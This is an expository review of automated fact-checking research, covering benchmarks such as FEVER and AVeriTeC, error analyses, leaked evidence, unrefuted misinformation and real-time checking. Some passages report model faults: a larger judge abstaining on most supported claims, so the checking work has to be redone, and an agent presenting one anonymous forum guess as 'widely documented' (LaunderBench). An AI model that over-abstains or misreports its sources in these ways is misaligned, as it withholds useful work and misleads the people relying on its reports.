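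Later datasets tried to fix this and other weaknesses. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) introduced VitaminC, a dataset that takes its contrasting pairs from Wikipedia's revision history. It was built by collecting about 200 million revisions and storing every changed sentence as it was before and after the edit. A claim can agree with the old sentence and conflict with the new one, so a model has to read the version it is given.

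*FEVEROUS* (2021) accepts table cells as well as sentences as evidence, and tried to limit clues to the verdict in the wording of its claims. It has 87,026 claims, according to *ClaimPKG* (2025), and its first system scored only 0.18 out of 1. The claims in *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) need evidence from as many as four articles, and an existing model got much worse as the number of articles rose. HoVer's only labels are Supported and Not Supported, so a claim that Wikipedia contradicts gets the same label as one that it never mentions.

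Scores on FEVER have risen a great deal since 2018, but researchers often measure different things. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, report 95.66% for a small Llama model that they trained on FEVER. They supplied the right documents and left out every claim labeled Not Enough Information. Pavlíček and colleagues (2026) tested a small general-purpose model on 216 claims. It had to search all 5.4 million Wikipedia pages and recognise when there wasn't enough information to judge a claim, and it scored 63.4%.

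| System | Searches Wikipedia itself | Needs correct evidence to score | Test includes Not Enough Information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorne and colleagues, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 31.87% |
| The same system, labels only | Yes | No | Yes | 50.91% |
| Best team in the 2018 competition | Yes | Yes | Yes | 64.21% |
| RoBERTa, claim only, 2020 | No | No | Yes | 61.50% |
| RoBERTa with evidence, 2020 | No | No | Yes | 88.93% |
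| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | No | No | No | 95.66% |
| Pavlíček and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | 63.4% |

### The Labor Day error

A low score can come from the search or from the judge, and Pavlíček and colleagues designed their November 2026 study to tell the two apart. They used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, and 93 from FEVER 2.0, which contains claims that people wrote to trip up fact-checking software. The judge was the nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, an open model from Alibaba.

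The first experiment replaced the full corpora with tiny collections that held only the annotators' evidence, so that the search could hardly fail. A single search gave the judge the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. It labelled 34 of these Not Enough Information when the correct label was Supported or Refuted, although the judge had received the complete evidence for 33 of them.

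One of the 33 is a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity:

1. The search returns the right sentence, which says that the holiday honours exactly those contributions.
2. The judge's written reasoning concludes that the sentence refutes the claim, and the judge marks the sentence as refuting it.
3. In the field for the verdict, the judge nevertheless enters "supported".
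4. A separate program checks the verdict, finds no supporting passage behind it, and changes it to Not Enough Information.

The search and the reasoning both worked, but the final answer was wrong. The claim's awkward phrasing probably contributed, and an annotator might use a phrase like "incapable of" to avoid "not". The judge made the same mistake on four other claims. Taking the verdict from the judge's assessment of the passages would have given the right answer in all five cases.

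The checking program caused 18 of the 33 errors. It is meant to stop the system from giving a verdict without a passage to support it, but one of its rules was badly designed. The rule required extra proof for claims that seemed to report what someone had said, which it identified by looking for certain words. It treated "35% of revenue goes to states" as a reported statement because "states" can be a verb. Seven of the ten verdicts this rule overturned had been correct. On the AVeriTeC claims, the program as a whole lowered the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65, one fewer than the system would have got by always answering Refuted. It made almost no difference on the Wikipedia claims.

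In the other 15 cases the judge itself answered Not Enough Information, which researchers call abstaining. Some of these abstentions are hard to call mistakes. For example, FEVER labels the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film as Refuted, based on evidence that describes it as science fiction. A film can be both, just as a person can be both Colombian and Canadian, so the judge followed the Shakira rule more closely than the annotators did.

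In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence showed that a claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site, but the judge treated this as inconclusive about whether the event had happened. That is logically correct, but a reader would want to know the story's source. Pavlíček and colleagues had a Claude model sort the abstentions by cause. No one independently checked the sorting, but the split between 18 and 15 does not depend on it.

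### What changes with a full corpus

Pavlíček and colleagues then checked the same claims against the full corpora, using the 2017 copy of Wikipedia for the two FEVER sets and archived web pages for AVeriTeC. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

| Dataset | Small collection | Full corpus |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% |

The drop in accuracy with Wikipedia came almost entirely from claims labeled Not Enough Information, where the number of correct verdicts fell from 49 of 65 to 14. Little of the drop was due to the search missing evidence. The search still found complete evidence for 109 of the 128 claims that had any, and the system was right on 101 of the 128 with either corpus.

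Most of these claims were easy to judge with the small collections, because for 39 of the 65 the collections contained nothing on the subject that could mislead the judge. The full Wikipedia has articles on the subject, and the judge usually treated them as enough to settle the claim. Thorne and colleagues' judge had the same problem in 2018 after training on random sentences. Some of the new verdicts may be justified, since volunteers relabeled 87 claims after the competition, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not check those verdicts.

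In AVeriTeC, by contrast, only 39 of the 99 claims that cite a web page had every cited page in the archive, and the judge received all the cited pages for just six. The small collections also contained answers that annotators wrote knowing the verdict, while the full corpus has only the pages. Some of the 29-point drop is therefore due to evidence that is harder to interpret.

This helps to explain why researchers disagree about whether retrieval is the main problem. Usmanova and colleagues concluded that it is. In Thorne and colleagues' review of 961 errors by the original FEVER system, the search had found no correct evidence in 58% of cases, while the judge had suitable evidence and misread it in 14%. The small collections seem to show the reverse. The table counts the errors Pavlíček and colleagues found on claims that had evidence, across all three datasets:

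| What happened to the evidence | Small collection | Full corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the corpus | 0 | 37 |
| In the corpus, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, then dropped from the final selection | 2 | 3 |
| Reached the judge, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Software failure | 4 | 2 |

When the evidence is easy to find, the remaining errors are errors of judgement. With the full corpora, most errors involve evidence the judge never received, which fits Usmanova and colleagues' conclusion. In 37 cases, however, the evidence was missing, so a better search engine could not have found it. All 37 are AVeriTeC claims, and other pages might have been enough to settle some of them.

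When a system checked claims against the full Wikipedia, 51 of its 78 errors were on claims labeled Not Enough Information. Perfect retrieval would not fix those errors, because there is no evidence to retrieve. The system needs a verification step that can distinguish passages that are only about the claim's subject from passages that show whether the claim is true.

These numbers come from one small model, and the team had used all 293 claims while developing the system. Accuracy was similar, however, on 714 new Wikipedia claims. When the team sent the same requests a second time, the judge's verdict changed on 20 of the 293 claims, even though the settings were meant to make its output repeatable.

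### Larger judges

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested whether a larger model would help. They gave several open models the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims. For each claim, the models received the annotators' evidence mixed with passages about other claims, and could not search for more.

| Judge | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Verdicts other than Not Enough Information | Share of those that were correct |
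|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30 billion | 99 | 79 | 72% |

The smallest model did best because it was the least likely to answer Not Enough Information. One claim names two men who threw bacon at a mosque and says they got eight months in jail. The evidence describes the attack and the sentences but does not name the men. The 9-billion-parameter model answered Supported, as the annotators had, and called the missing names a minor gap. The 27-billion-parameter model answered Not Enough Information because nothing linked those names to the event.

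The larger model's answer is more careful and follows the prompt, which asked for evidence of the whole claim. If two other men had thrown the bacon, this answer would have avoided a false accusation. But the model answered Not Enough Information on 59 of the 105 claims labeled Supported, so a fact-checker using it would have to redo much of the work.

The team wrote the prompt while working with the 9-billion-parameter model, compressed all the models to save memory, and turned off their step-by-step reasoning. A different setup might well have reversed the ranking. All four models are also far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than any of them when Usmanova and colleagues gave it human-selected evidence, although the two samples had different mixes of claims. The safe conclusion is that size alone does not make a model better at judging claims,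 at least among models that can run on one machine.

Asking the 9-billion-parameter model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised the number of claims it judged correctly from 186 to 196. The team also tried a more elaborate procedure, in which some model calls propose quotations for and against the claim and another call assesses each quotation without knowing which side proposed it. With the same model in every role, this procedure was right on only 164 claims, because it abstained on almost half of the claims tested. When the team used the procedure's verdict where it reached one and the model's single-call verdict otherwise, the total was 195, about the same as the majority vote, which took a similar amount of computing.

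### Reading or remembering

A language model may base its verdict on what it learned in training rather than on the passages it cites. If so, a reader who checks those passages learns little about why the system reached that verdict.

To test whether models rely on the evidence they are given, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the real evidence and left only passages about other claims. The models should then have abstained, but the 9-billion-parameter model still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims and the 27-billion-parameter model on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the correct label. The models may have remembered the answers, or some of the passages may have been relevant by chance.

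Some of the verdicts cannot be excused in this way. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the procedure with an auditor returned Refuted and quoted a leftover passage that mentioned a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine but had nothing to do with animals.

Deng and colleagues used a more systematic test. They gave a model a claim and a document, and asked it for a verdict and the sentences that justify it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, four times in all. A model that relies on its evidence should switch to Not Enough Information as soon as the evidence is gone, and so keep close to none of its initial accuracy. The table shows how much of that accuracy the models kept on FEVER.

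| Model | Accuracy with the whole document | Kept after one deletion | Kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training on FEVER | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deleted evidence | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

Ordinary training produced the most accurate model, which was also the one least affected by removing the evidence. To fix this, Deng and colleagues trained the model on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it, when the correct answer was Not Enough Information. This lowered accuracy by half a point and almost eliminated the problem. It worked nearly as well on claims about science, climate and COVID-19, which the model had not seen in training.

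When the model keeps its verdict after a sentence of evidence is deleted, Deng and colleagues attribute this to knowledge stored in the model. They found some support for this explanation, because the model's internal activity moved towards the pattern it shows when it has no document. But there are other possible causes, such as another sentence in the document that still supports the verdict, in which case keeping the verdict can be reasonable.

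The 89% figure also has a simpler explanation. Ordinary training used no claims labeled Not Enough Information, so the model was unlikely to give that answer. That left Supported and Refuted, and the model still chose correctly about 86% of the time after four deletions. RoBERTa had scored 79% on the same choice when given only the claim. Clues in FEVER's wording could account for much of the result, and Deng and colleagues' test cannot separate the effect of those clues from the effect of memory.

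In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) changed the evidence instead of deleting it. The study used 190 claims in each of four languages. The evidence for each claim was a fact-checker's article, from which another model had removed any sentence that revealed the verdict. Llama 3.1 8B, which Deng and colleagues also tested, scored 80.00% in English, 70.53% in German, 24.74% in Greek and 17.89% in Romanian.

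Almost all the English and Romanian claims were Refuted, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored at least 90% in both languages. The scores mostly show how often the model answered Refuted. The claims also differ between languages, so comparing scores directly is risky, and it is fairer to compare the same claims in translation. Machine translation into English raised the Romanian score to 50.53% and the Greek score to 64.21%. Much of the gap therefore comes from the model's weakness in Romanian and Greek.

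Shah then altered details in the most relevant English sentences. Llama's score fell from 80.00% to 22.11% with the milder alterations and to 16.84% with the heavier ones. A model answering from memory alone would have kept its score, so on these claims, at least, Llama based its answers on the passages.

Shah treats the fall as a failure, which it is for anyone who wants to know whether a claim is true. But if the altered sentences no longer contradicted a claim, Refuted was no longer the right verdict on that evidence. Deng and colleagues' training pushes a judge to rely entirely on its passages, which leaves it unable to detect when they are false. A judge that also draws on memory might detect the problem, but then a reader cannot tell whether the verdict came from the cited evidence.

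## False claims that no existing source contradicts

The systems described so far can refute a claim only if they find a passage that conflicts with it. Such a passage usually exists for FEVER's false claims, because annotators wrote them by altering sentences from Wikipedia. People who post misinformation don't write it this way, and there may be no existing source that contradicts it.

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that most misinformation consists of false claims that no existing source contradicts. They contrast a claim from FEVER, "Telemundo is an English-language television network," with one checked by PolitiFact, that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Any decent description of Telemundo refutes the first by mentioning that the network broadcasts in Spanish. But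 before fact-checkers looked into the second, no source stated that vaccine production would not harm sharks, because nobody had a reason to write that.

Fact-checkers refuted the claim about sharks and COVID-19 vaccines by finding out why people believed it. Squalene comes from sharks, and the claim rested on the false assumption that the vaccines used it. But an article about squalene does not contradict the claim, so a system that looks only for contradictions would not use it as evidence.

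If someone were about to kill half a million sharks, credible outlets would probably have reported it, so their silence is some evidence against the claim. This evidence is stronger when a true claim would be more likely to get coverage. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and credible outlets never report false claims of this kind. If they would report a true one 90% of the time, finding no report lowers the probability that the claim is true from 50% to about 9%. If they would report it only 10% of the time, as might happen with a private bribe, finding no report lowers the probability only to about 47%. A judge that follows FEVER's rules would answer Not Enough Information in both cases.

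### Finding out what the claimant relied on

When fact-checkers have no counter-evidence, they ask how the person who made the claim knows it. Glockner and colleagues use the term *source guarantee* for knowledge that a document is, or refers to, the source that person relied on. With that knowledge, a fact-checker no longer has to show that the claim is impossible, only that the source doesn't support it or is untrustworthy.

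One claim, that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank and cash app accounts in 2022, came from a misreading of tax legislation. The legislation does not mention or deny the claim, so it helps only a fact-checker who knows that the claim was based on it. Another claim, that a terrorist in Barcelona was Barack Obama's cousin, came from a satirical article. A document stating that the two men were unrelated would be hard to find, but a fact-checker who has found the satirical article does not need one.

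Software that compares only the wording of a claim with the wording of documents runs into a circular problem. One false claim described a protest in the Netherlands against gas extraction as a protest against COVID-19 measures. A news report about the gas protest contradicts the claim only if both describe the same event, and the country could have had two protests. Since the descriptions differ, the software could link the report to the claim only if it had already established that the claim misdescribes the protest, which is what it needs the link to show.

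Glockner and colleagues see two ways to avoid this circularity. The system can find counter-evidence that refutes the claim regardless of who made it and why, or it can identify the source from information beyond the claim's wording, such as where the post appeared and what it linked to. The problem is therefore worst for systems that receive only a sentence. Rewriting a post as a self-contained claim adds to the problem because it tends to discard the links, photos and surrounding conversation that could help identify the source.

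### How fact-checkers refuted 75 claims

Glockner and colleagues read 100 fact-checks of false or mostly false claims, 50 from PolitiFact and 50 from Snopes, to see how often the source matters. Half were from before 2019 and half from 2020 and 2021. They set aside 25 that involved scam websites, impostor messages or image analysis, and sorted the other 75 by the main way the fact-checker had refuted the claim.

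| Main way of refuting the claim | Needs the claimant's source | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the claimant's source or reasoning | Yes | 35 | 46.7% |
| The source is not credible, for example because it is satire | Yes | 14 | 18.7% |
| Counter-evidence alone | No | 20 | 26.7% |
| No trusted evidence supports the claim | No | 5 | 6.7% |
| Expert statements alone | No | 1 | 1.3% |

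Fact-checkers relied on the claimant's source for 49 of the 75 claims, or about two-thirds. Only the 20 claims in the third row suit a system that looks for contradictions, and some of those would be hard to refute. An interview transcript is enough to refute the claim that nobody ever asked Ron DeSantis about the coronavirus. But to refute Donald Trump's claim that illegal immigration "wasn't a subject that was on anybody's mind" until he announced his candidacy, a system would have to find the date of the announcement and compare how often people mentioned the subject before and after it.

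It is also hard to tell from a claim alone which approach will work. Fact-checkers refuted the claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate by tracing it to a ten-year-old document from USAID, the American aid agency. The claim looks like one that official statistics could settle, but no comparable statistics existed.

The sample has only 75 claims, so sampling error alone means the true share could be from about 55% to 76%. Both organisations are American and check claims they consider important, from English-speaking countries with plentiful public records. The sorting also takes judgement, since a fact-check may use several approaches. In a pilot, two of the researchers agreed on nine claims out of ten.

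A larger difficulty is that fact-checkers may have been able to refute a claim in other ways than the one they used. Someone who has traced a story to a satirical website has no reason to keep looking for counter-evidence. Counter-evidence may therefore have existed for some of the 49 claims, and a good search might have found it. The sample is strong evidence that fact-checkers rely on tracing claims to their sources, but weaker evidence that software would have to do the same.

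### Evidence that fact-checkers created

Once a fact-checker publishes an article about sharks and vaccines, the counter-evidence that was missing exists. Researchers who collect old claims and then search the web for evidence therefore often find the fact-check itself, which Glockner and colleagues call *leaked evidence*. A system that uses it may score well even if it cannot check claims that have not yet been fact-checked.

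They looked for leaks in MultiFC, a large dataset of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations, whose creators had used Google to gather evidence. Removing the fact-checkers' websites would not solve the problem, because other people repeat their findings. For the claim that the country singer Merle Haggard left his estate to an LGBT group, the evidence includes a Pinterest page that calls the story fake news. Glockner and colleagues therefore searched for telltale phrases as well as web addresses. Among 16,244 false or misleading claims, they found leaks for 11,267, which they report as 69.7%. (The two counts give 69.4%.)

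The real figure is probably higher. The team read the evidence for 100 claims that the search had flagged and 100 that it had not, and found leaks in 97 and 32 of them respectively. Together these results suggest that about 77% of the claims had leaked evidence. Only five of the unflagged claims had evidence that refuted them without a leak. Forty had supporting evidence, usually because the search had found more misinformation, though five of the false claims had since become true.

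The team then trained BERT, a small language model from Google, to predict the fact-checkers' ratings. On PolitiFact claims, it was right 59.3% of the time when there was leaked evidence and 25.9% when there wasn't. On Snopes claims, the figures were 68.7% and 57.2%. Giving the model the claims as well as the search results barely improved its overall accuracy on PolitiFact, from 51.3% to 51.9%. Claims with and without leaks could differ in other ways, but leaks also affected accuracy when the team tested the model on the same claims with each kind of evidence.

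BERT's results are a poor indicator of how much current models depend on leaks. GPT-4's score fell only slightly when Tian and colleagues blocked PolitiFact's website, though the model may have memorized some of PolitiFact's verdicts.

The research data of the time had other weaknesses besides leaks. Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 datasets, ten of which contained real misinformation, and none of the ten had evidence that was both free of leaks and sufficient to justify the verdicts. One of them used passages that Snopes had cited in its own fact-checks. In 45.5% of cases, annotators could not tell whether the passage supported or contradicted the claim. An article about squalene would have the same problem, because it becomes relevant only when someone explains how squalene is connected to vaccines.

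### Giving models the fact-checks on purpose

Finding an existing fact-check counts as test leakage only if the test is supposed to represent a new claim. In everyday use, a system should look for existing fact-checks, which is the purpose of claim matching. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. They asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to rate more than 6,000 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale, from True to Pants on Fire.

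Models without search did badly, with macro-F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason step by step before answering did only slightly better. The team then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the three, six or nine summaries most similar to the claim. This raised macro-F1 by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's rating. The summary of the article about the claim being tested was among the first three results 96% of the time and among the first six 98% of the time, so a model could do well by copying the rating. The experiment shows that models can find and apply an existing fact-check, even when they have to choose among six similar ratings. It can't establish DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion that the models' main limitation is access to the right information rather than their reasoning, because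 the information the models were given included the answer.

Ordinary web search sometimes had much the same effect. It raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 by 0.50, and 46% of GPT-4o's answers with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Google's Gemini 2.0 models almost never cited a page and did no better with search. These models are from early 2025, and newer ones may search more reliably. But DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, where there would be no fact-check to find.

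### A dataset designed to prevent leaks

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) was an attempt to build a test with real claims and realistic evidence. It contains 4,568 claims that 50 organisations had fact-checked. Annotators broke each fact-check into questions and answered them with web evidence that had to date from before the claim. Their chance-corrected agreement on the verdicts was 0.619.

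For the 1,000 newer claims in the 2025 competition, one annotator wrote questions and answers and gave a verdict. A second annotator then gave a verdict from only the claim and those answers. If the two disagreed, another pair tried, and if they also disagreed, the organisers discarded the claim. This keeps out insufficient evidence, but it probably removes some of the hardest claims.

AVeriTeC adds a fourth label, *conflicting evidence/cherry-picking*, for claims that the evidence partly supports or that leave out something important. For example, an American politician claimed in November 2020 that the United States had reduced greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. Emissions had fallen from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

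The competitions based on this design give credit for a verdict only if the system also finds suitable evidence. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) reports on the first competition. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) describe the second in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, and Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe the latest in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*. Every claim in the latest competition came with at least one image.

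| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the test | 1,215 | 1,000 | 352, with images |
| Share labeled Refuted | 66.5% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| How the organisers compared evidence with the annotators' | Shared words | A language model, threshold 0.5 | A language model, threshold 0.3 |
| Winning score | 63% | 33.2% | 54.6% |

The winning scores are a poor measure of progress because the tests differ so much. The 2025 score is low partly because the evidence standard was stricter and the rules excluded large commercial models. In 2026 the leading teams used models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the automatic ratings of evidence agreed only weakly with human ratings. For the winning team, HUMANE, the two sets of ratings hardly agreed at all on how much of the annotators' evidence the team had found.

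In all three competitions, systems did poorly on claims labeled Not Enough Evidence (AVeriTeC's name for Not Enough Information) and on claims with conflicting evidence. In 2025 no system scored above 0.1 on either kind. In 2026 HUMANE got none of the roughly 21 Not Enough Evidence claims right. The organisers' basic system, which came last overall, had the best score on them, 0.19. HUMANE scored 0.29 on claims with conflicting evidence, or about two out of seven, and every other system scored zero.

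So few claims have these labels that the exact scores mean little, and a team can avoid the labels entirely with almost no effect on its overall score, as some did in 2025. Human evaluators who read a sample of the retrieved evidence also found that systems answered Supported or Refuted in about 70% of the cases where the evaluators considered the evidence insufficient. This fault matters most for new rumours, because the evidence about them is often insufficient.

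Akhtar and colleagues also report a small experiment that bears directly on the shark problem. For 20 claims, they compared how often different searches found all the evidence needed:

| What went into the search engine | Claims with complete evidence |
|---|---|
| The claim itself | 6 of 20 |
| Questions written by a model | 9 of 20 |
| Questions written by annotators | 16 of 20 |
| All the queries used to build the competition's collection, some based on the annotators' answers | 19 of 20 |

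The evidence was usually on the web, but a search for the claim itself usually missed some of it. The annotators knew what to ask because they had read the fact-check, but someone checking the shark claim for the first time would have to think of searching for squalene. The competition made this easier by giving teams a collection of pages that included the annotators' sources.

### Keeping later knowledge out of a test

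A date limit on evidence is hard to enforce. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) excludes more than 150 fact-checking domains and limits search results to pages from before the claim. But search engines still return some later pages under such a filter, according to research cited in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026). A Japanese test instead accepts evidence only from an approved list of accountable sources and excludes two fact-checking websites, according to *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026).

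None of these filters can remove what a model learned in training. That may explain why Claude Opus 4.8 did so well without evidence in Usmanova and colleagues' test, since the AVeriTeC claims were old enough that its training data could have included the fact-checks. Cao and colleagues compared scores on claims from before and after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ends. HUMANE scored 73% on the later claims and 53% on the earlier ones, so there is no sign that memorization raised its scores. However, only 22 claims were that recent, and Cao and colleagues suspect that evidence on recent events is easier to find.

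Even good results from searching the live web need careful interpretation. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reports 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC for a system that searches the live web with a four-billion-parameter model. That is impressive for such a small model, but always answering Refuted would score between 61% and 72%, depending on the AVeriTeC test set.

### Systems that trace sources

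Glockner and colleagues wrote about software that retrieves passages and compares them with a claim. An AI agent in 2026 can also open the original post, follow its links and look for the document behind it. Their argument doesn't rule out such an agent. The circularity remains when the post gives no clue to its source, but in other cases how well agents can trace the source is an open question.

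Reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, is one way to check a claim that no existing source contradicts. If a photo captioned as a protest against COVID-19 measures also appears in an earlier report about gas extraction, the match shows that both refer to the same event, even though the descriptions disagree. Fact-checkers had used reverse image search for 67% of the test claims in the 2026 competition. A single search engine may find no relevant pages, so Cao and colleagues recommend using several.

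For text, researchers are trying to teach agents to work as fact-checkers do. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives agents written guidance on looking for the original transcript of a quotation, tracing a statistic to its origin, deciding whether sources are independent, and interpreting a lack of evidence. Checking the shark and Morocco claims required these steps.

An agent that doesn't trace sources may mistake repetition for confirmation. In an example from *LaunderBench* (2026), an agent reports that a place called Veramoor dates from 1204 and that this is "widely documented across multiple sources". Every page gives that year, but the citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. Several strong models and some inexpensive ones avoid this mistake, so it is not inherent to the technology. It is still a risk for systems that use cheaper models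 for searching, and it makes false claims look Supported, which is worse than leaving them undecided.

Finding the source is also not enough if the judge has no way to decide what it implies about the claim. Snopes and PolitiFact called 14 of the 75 claims in Glockner and colleagues' sample false because the source was not credible, whereas Pavlíček and colleagues' judge treated satirical sources as inconclusive. A verdict such as "the only known source for this is a satirical website" might help readers more than "False" or "Not Enough Information".

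Some sources will remain inaccessible to any automated agent. A claim may come from a private message or a paywalled document, or the person who posted it may have made it up. A human fact-checker can telephone someone to ask about such a claim.

### Claims less than a day old

The best test of the missing-evidence argument is to check claims before anyone else has. In a study published in November 2026, Arya and colleagues did this over six days, comparing the verdicts of their system, RealTiCheck, with those of seven professional fact-checkers on 174 claims less than 24 hours old. The system searches for news about a claim, has a language model assess the results, and decides whether the available evidence supports it.

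RealTiCheck labels a claim supported if a large enough share of the evidence supports it. If four of ten relevant articles support a claim, the system labels it supported at a 25% threshold but not at a 75% threshold. On the new claims, the 75% threshold gave a precision of 0.88 for the supported label, so the fact-checkers disagreed with about one in eight of the system's supported labels. The 25% threshold balanced precision and recall better, with an F1 of 0.83. Where the fact-checkers were unanimous, RealTiCheck reached an F1 of 0.87.

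A newsroom could use the strict setting on an ordinary day, when a false assurance would do more harm than a delay, and the looser setting when it needs to clear many claims quickly. Arya and colleagues also found that a simple majority vote among the pieces of evidence often did worse than a well-chosen threshold.

These results are encouraging, but they concern supported claims. RealTiCheck has two answers, "supports" and "does not support", and the second covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that nobody has written about yet. It would have correctly given the shark claim the second label on its first day, and would have done the same for a true story that only one witness had reported. The system avoids the problem of missing counter-evidence by not trying to refute claims, which is sensible for sorting them as long as nobody publishes "does not support" as "false".

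The F1 scores also depend on how many of the claims were supported. If 70% were, a program that always answered "supports" would score 0.82. The fact-checkers had only the evidence available at the time, so a verdict that matches theirs may still turn out to be wrong a week later.

On existing datasets, restricting the evidence to mainstream news improved the system's macro-F1 by 5.9%, restricting it to relevant documents gave a 14.7% improvement, and doing both gave 19.1%. The restriction to mainstream news may help less with a new rumour, which mainstream outlets may not have covered.

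### Misinformation that is cheap to write and costly to check

Language models can produce any number of claims that no source contradicts. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a fact-checker's time such text is likely to take up in *VEX-Bench*. They used seven models and seven prompting methods to generate 5,880 misleading articles on 60 topics, some from scratch and some by rewriting a factual article. A language model then rated how each article would look to someone deciding what to check.

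| What the rating covers | Lowest rating (1) | Highest rating (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Checkability | Opinion or rhetoric | Full of specific claims that evidence could disprove |
| Harm | No plausible harm | Severe, widespread or irreversible harm |
| Signs of a credible source | Unknown outlet, no institutions named | Authoritative outlet, many real institutions named |
| Resemblance to journalism | An obvious fake | Indistinguishable from real news |
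| Cost of verification | A minute to debunk | Several claims need experts, and some may be impossible to verify |

The VEX score combines these ratings with how readily a model produces the articles:

VEX = success rate × non-refusal rate × average rating

All three terms run from 0 to 1. If 90% of attempts succeed, the model refuses 20% of requests, and the average rating is 0.7, the score is about 0.50.

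Huang and colleagues found that high-scoring articles cost 3 to 169 times less to produce than to check with an AI agent. Some articles attributed invented claims to real government agencies, and the agent could not settle these without an expert or access to private data. As with the shark rumour, no existing source contradicts such claims, because agencies do not publish lists of reports they did not write. A fact-checker can call the agency, but that leaves less time for other claims.

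The ratings measure how hard an article looks to check. People rated a sample of the articles to validate the automatic ratings, but they saw only the text and could not search, so an article that looked hard to check might have taken a minute to debunk. The study also does not show that anyone has posted such articles or believed them. The cost comparison is for AI agents, whose prices change quickly, and a human investigation would usually cost more.

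## Human review by fact-checkers and platform users

Fact-checkers can lose time on misleading articles that are hard to check and on accurate posts that software flags by mistake. Suppose a platform runs a checking system on a million posts, of which 1% are false, and the system correctly classifies 90% of both the false and the accurate posts. It would flag 9,000 false posts and 99,000 accurate ones.

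| | Flagged as false | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Accurate posts | 99,000 | 891,000 | 990,000 |
| All posts | 108,000 | 892,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 108,000 flagged posts, or one in twelve, are false, because accurate posts are 99 times as common as false ones. The system would have to clear about 99% of accurate posts for half of its flags to be right.

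A platform that acted on every flag would therefore penalise eleven accurate posts for each false one, so people need to review the flags first. Reviewing them all at five minutes per post would take 9,000 hours. Reviewers make mistakes too. If they were also right 90% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated to the system's, they would confirm the flags on 8,100 false posts and 9,900 accurate ones. If they were right 99% of the time, they would confirm the flags on 8,910 false posts and 990 accurate ones.

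Checking posts that somebody already doubts also helps. Wack and Warren found that roughly half of the posts people asked Grok about were accurate. Given 1,000 such posts, the same system would flag 450 false ones and 50 accurate ones, so 90% of its flags would be correct.

A fact-checking tool that is right 90% of the time may not be accurate enough for politics. Getting one political claim in ten wrong "fuels the flames even further", a developer named Guess told an audience of fact-checkers, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2021). The discussion was about Squash, a tool meant to listen to a politician's speech and display a matching fact-check. Bill Adair, who worked on Squash, thought it would come close to replacing fact-checkers only if it could beat a team of them during a live debate.

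### What fact-checkers want from an explanation

Reviewers are more likely to catch an error if they can see how the system reached its verdict. *Show Me the Work* (2025) reports interviews with fact-checkers about their methods, their use of AI and the explanations they need. The fact-checkers wanted a system to explain its process in enough detail for someone to repeat it, which is also what the International Fact-Checking Network expects of their own articles.

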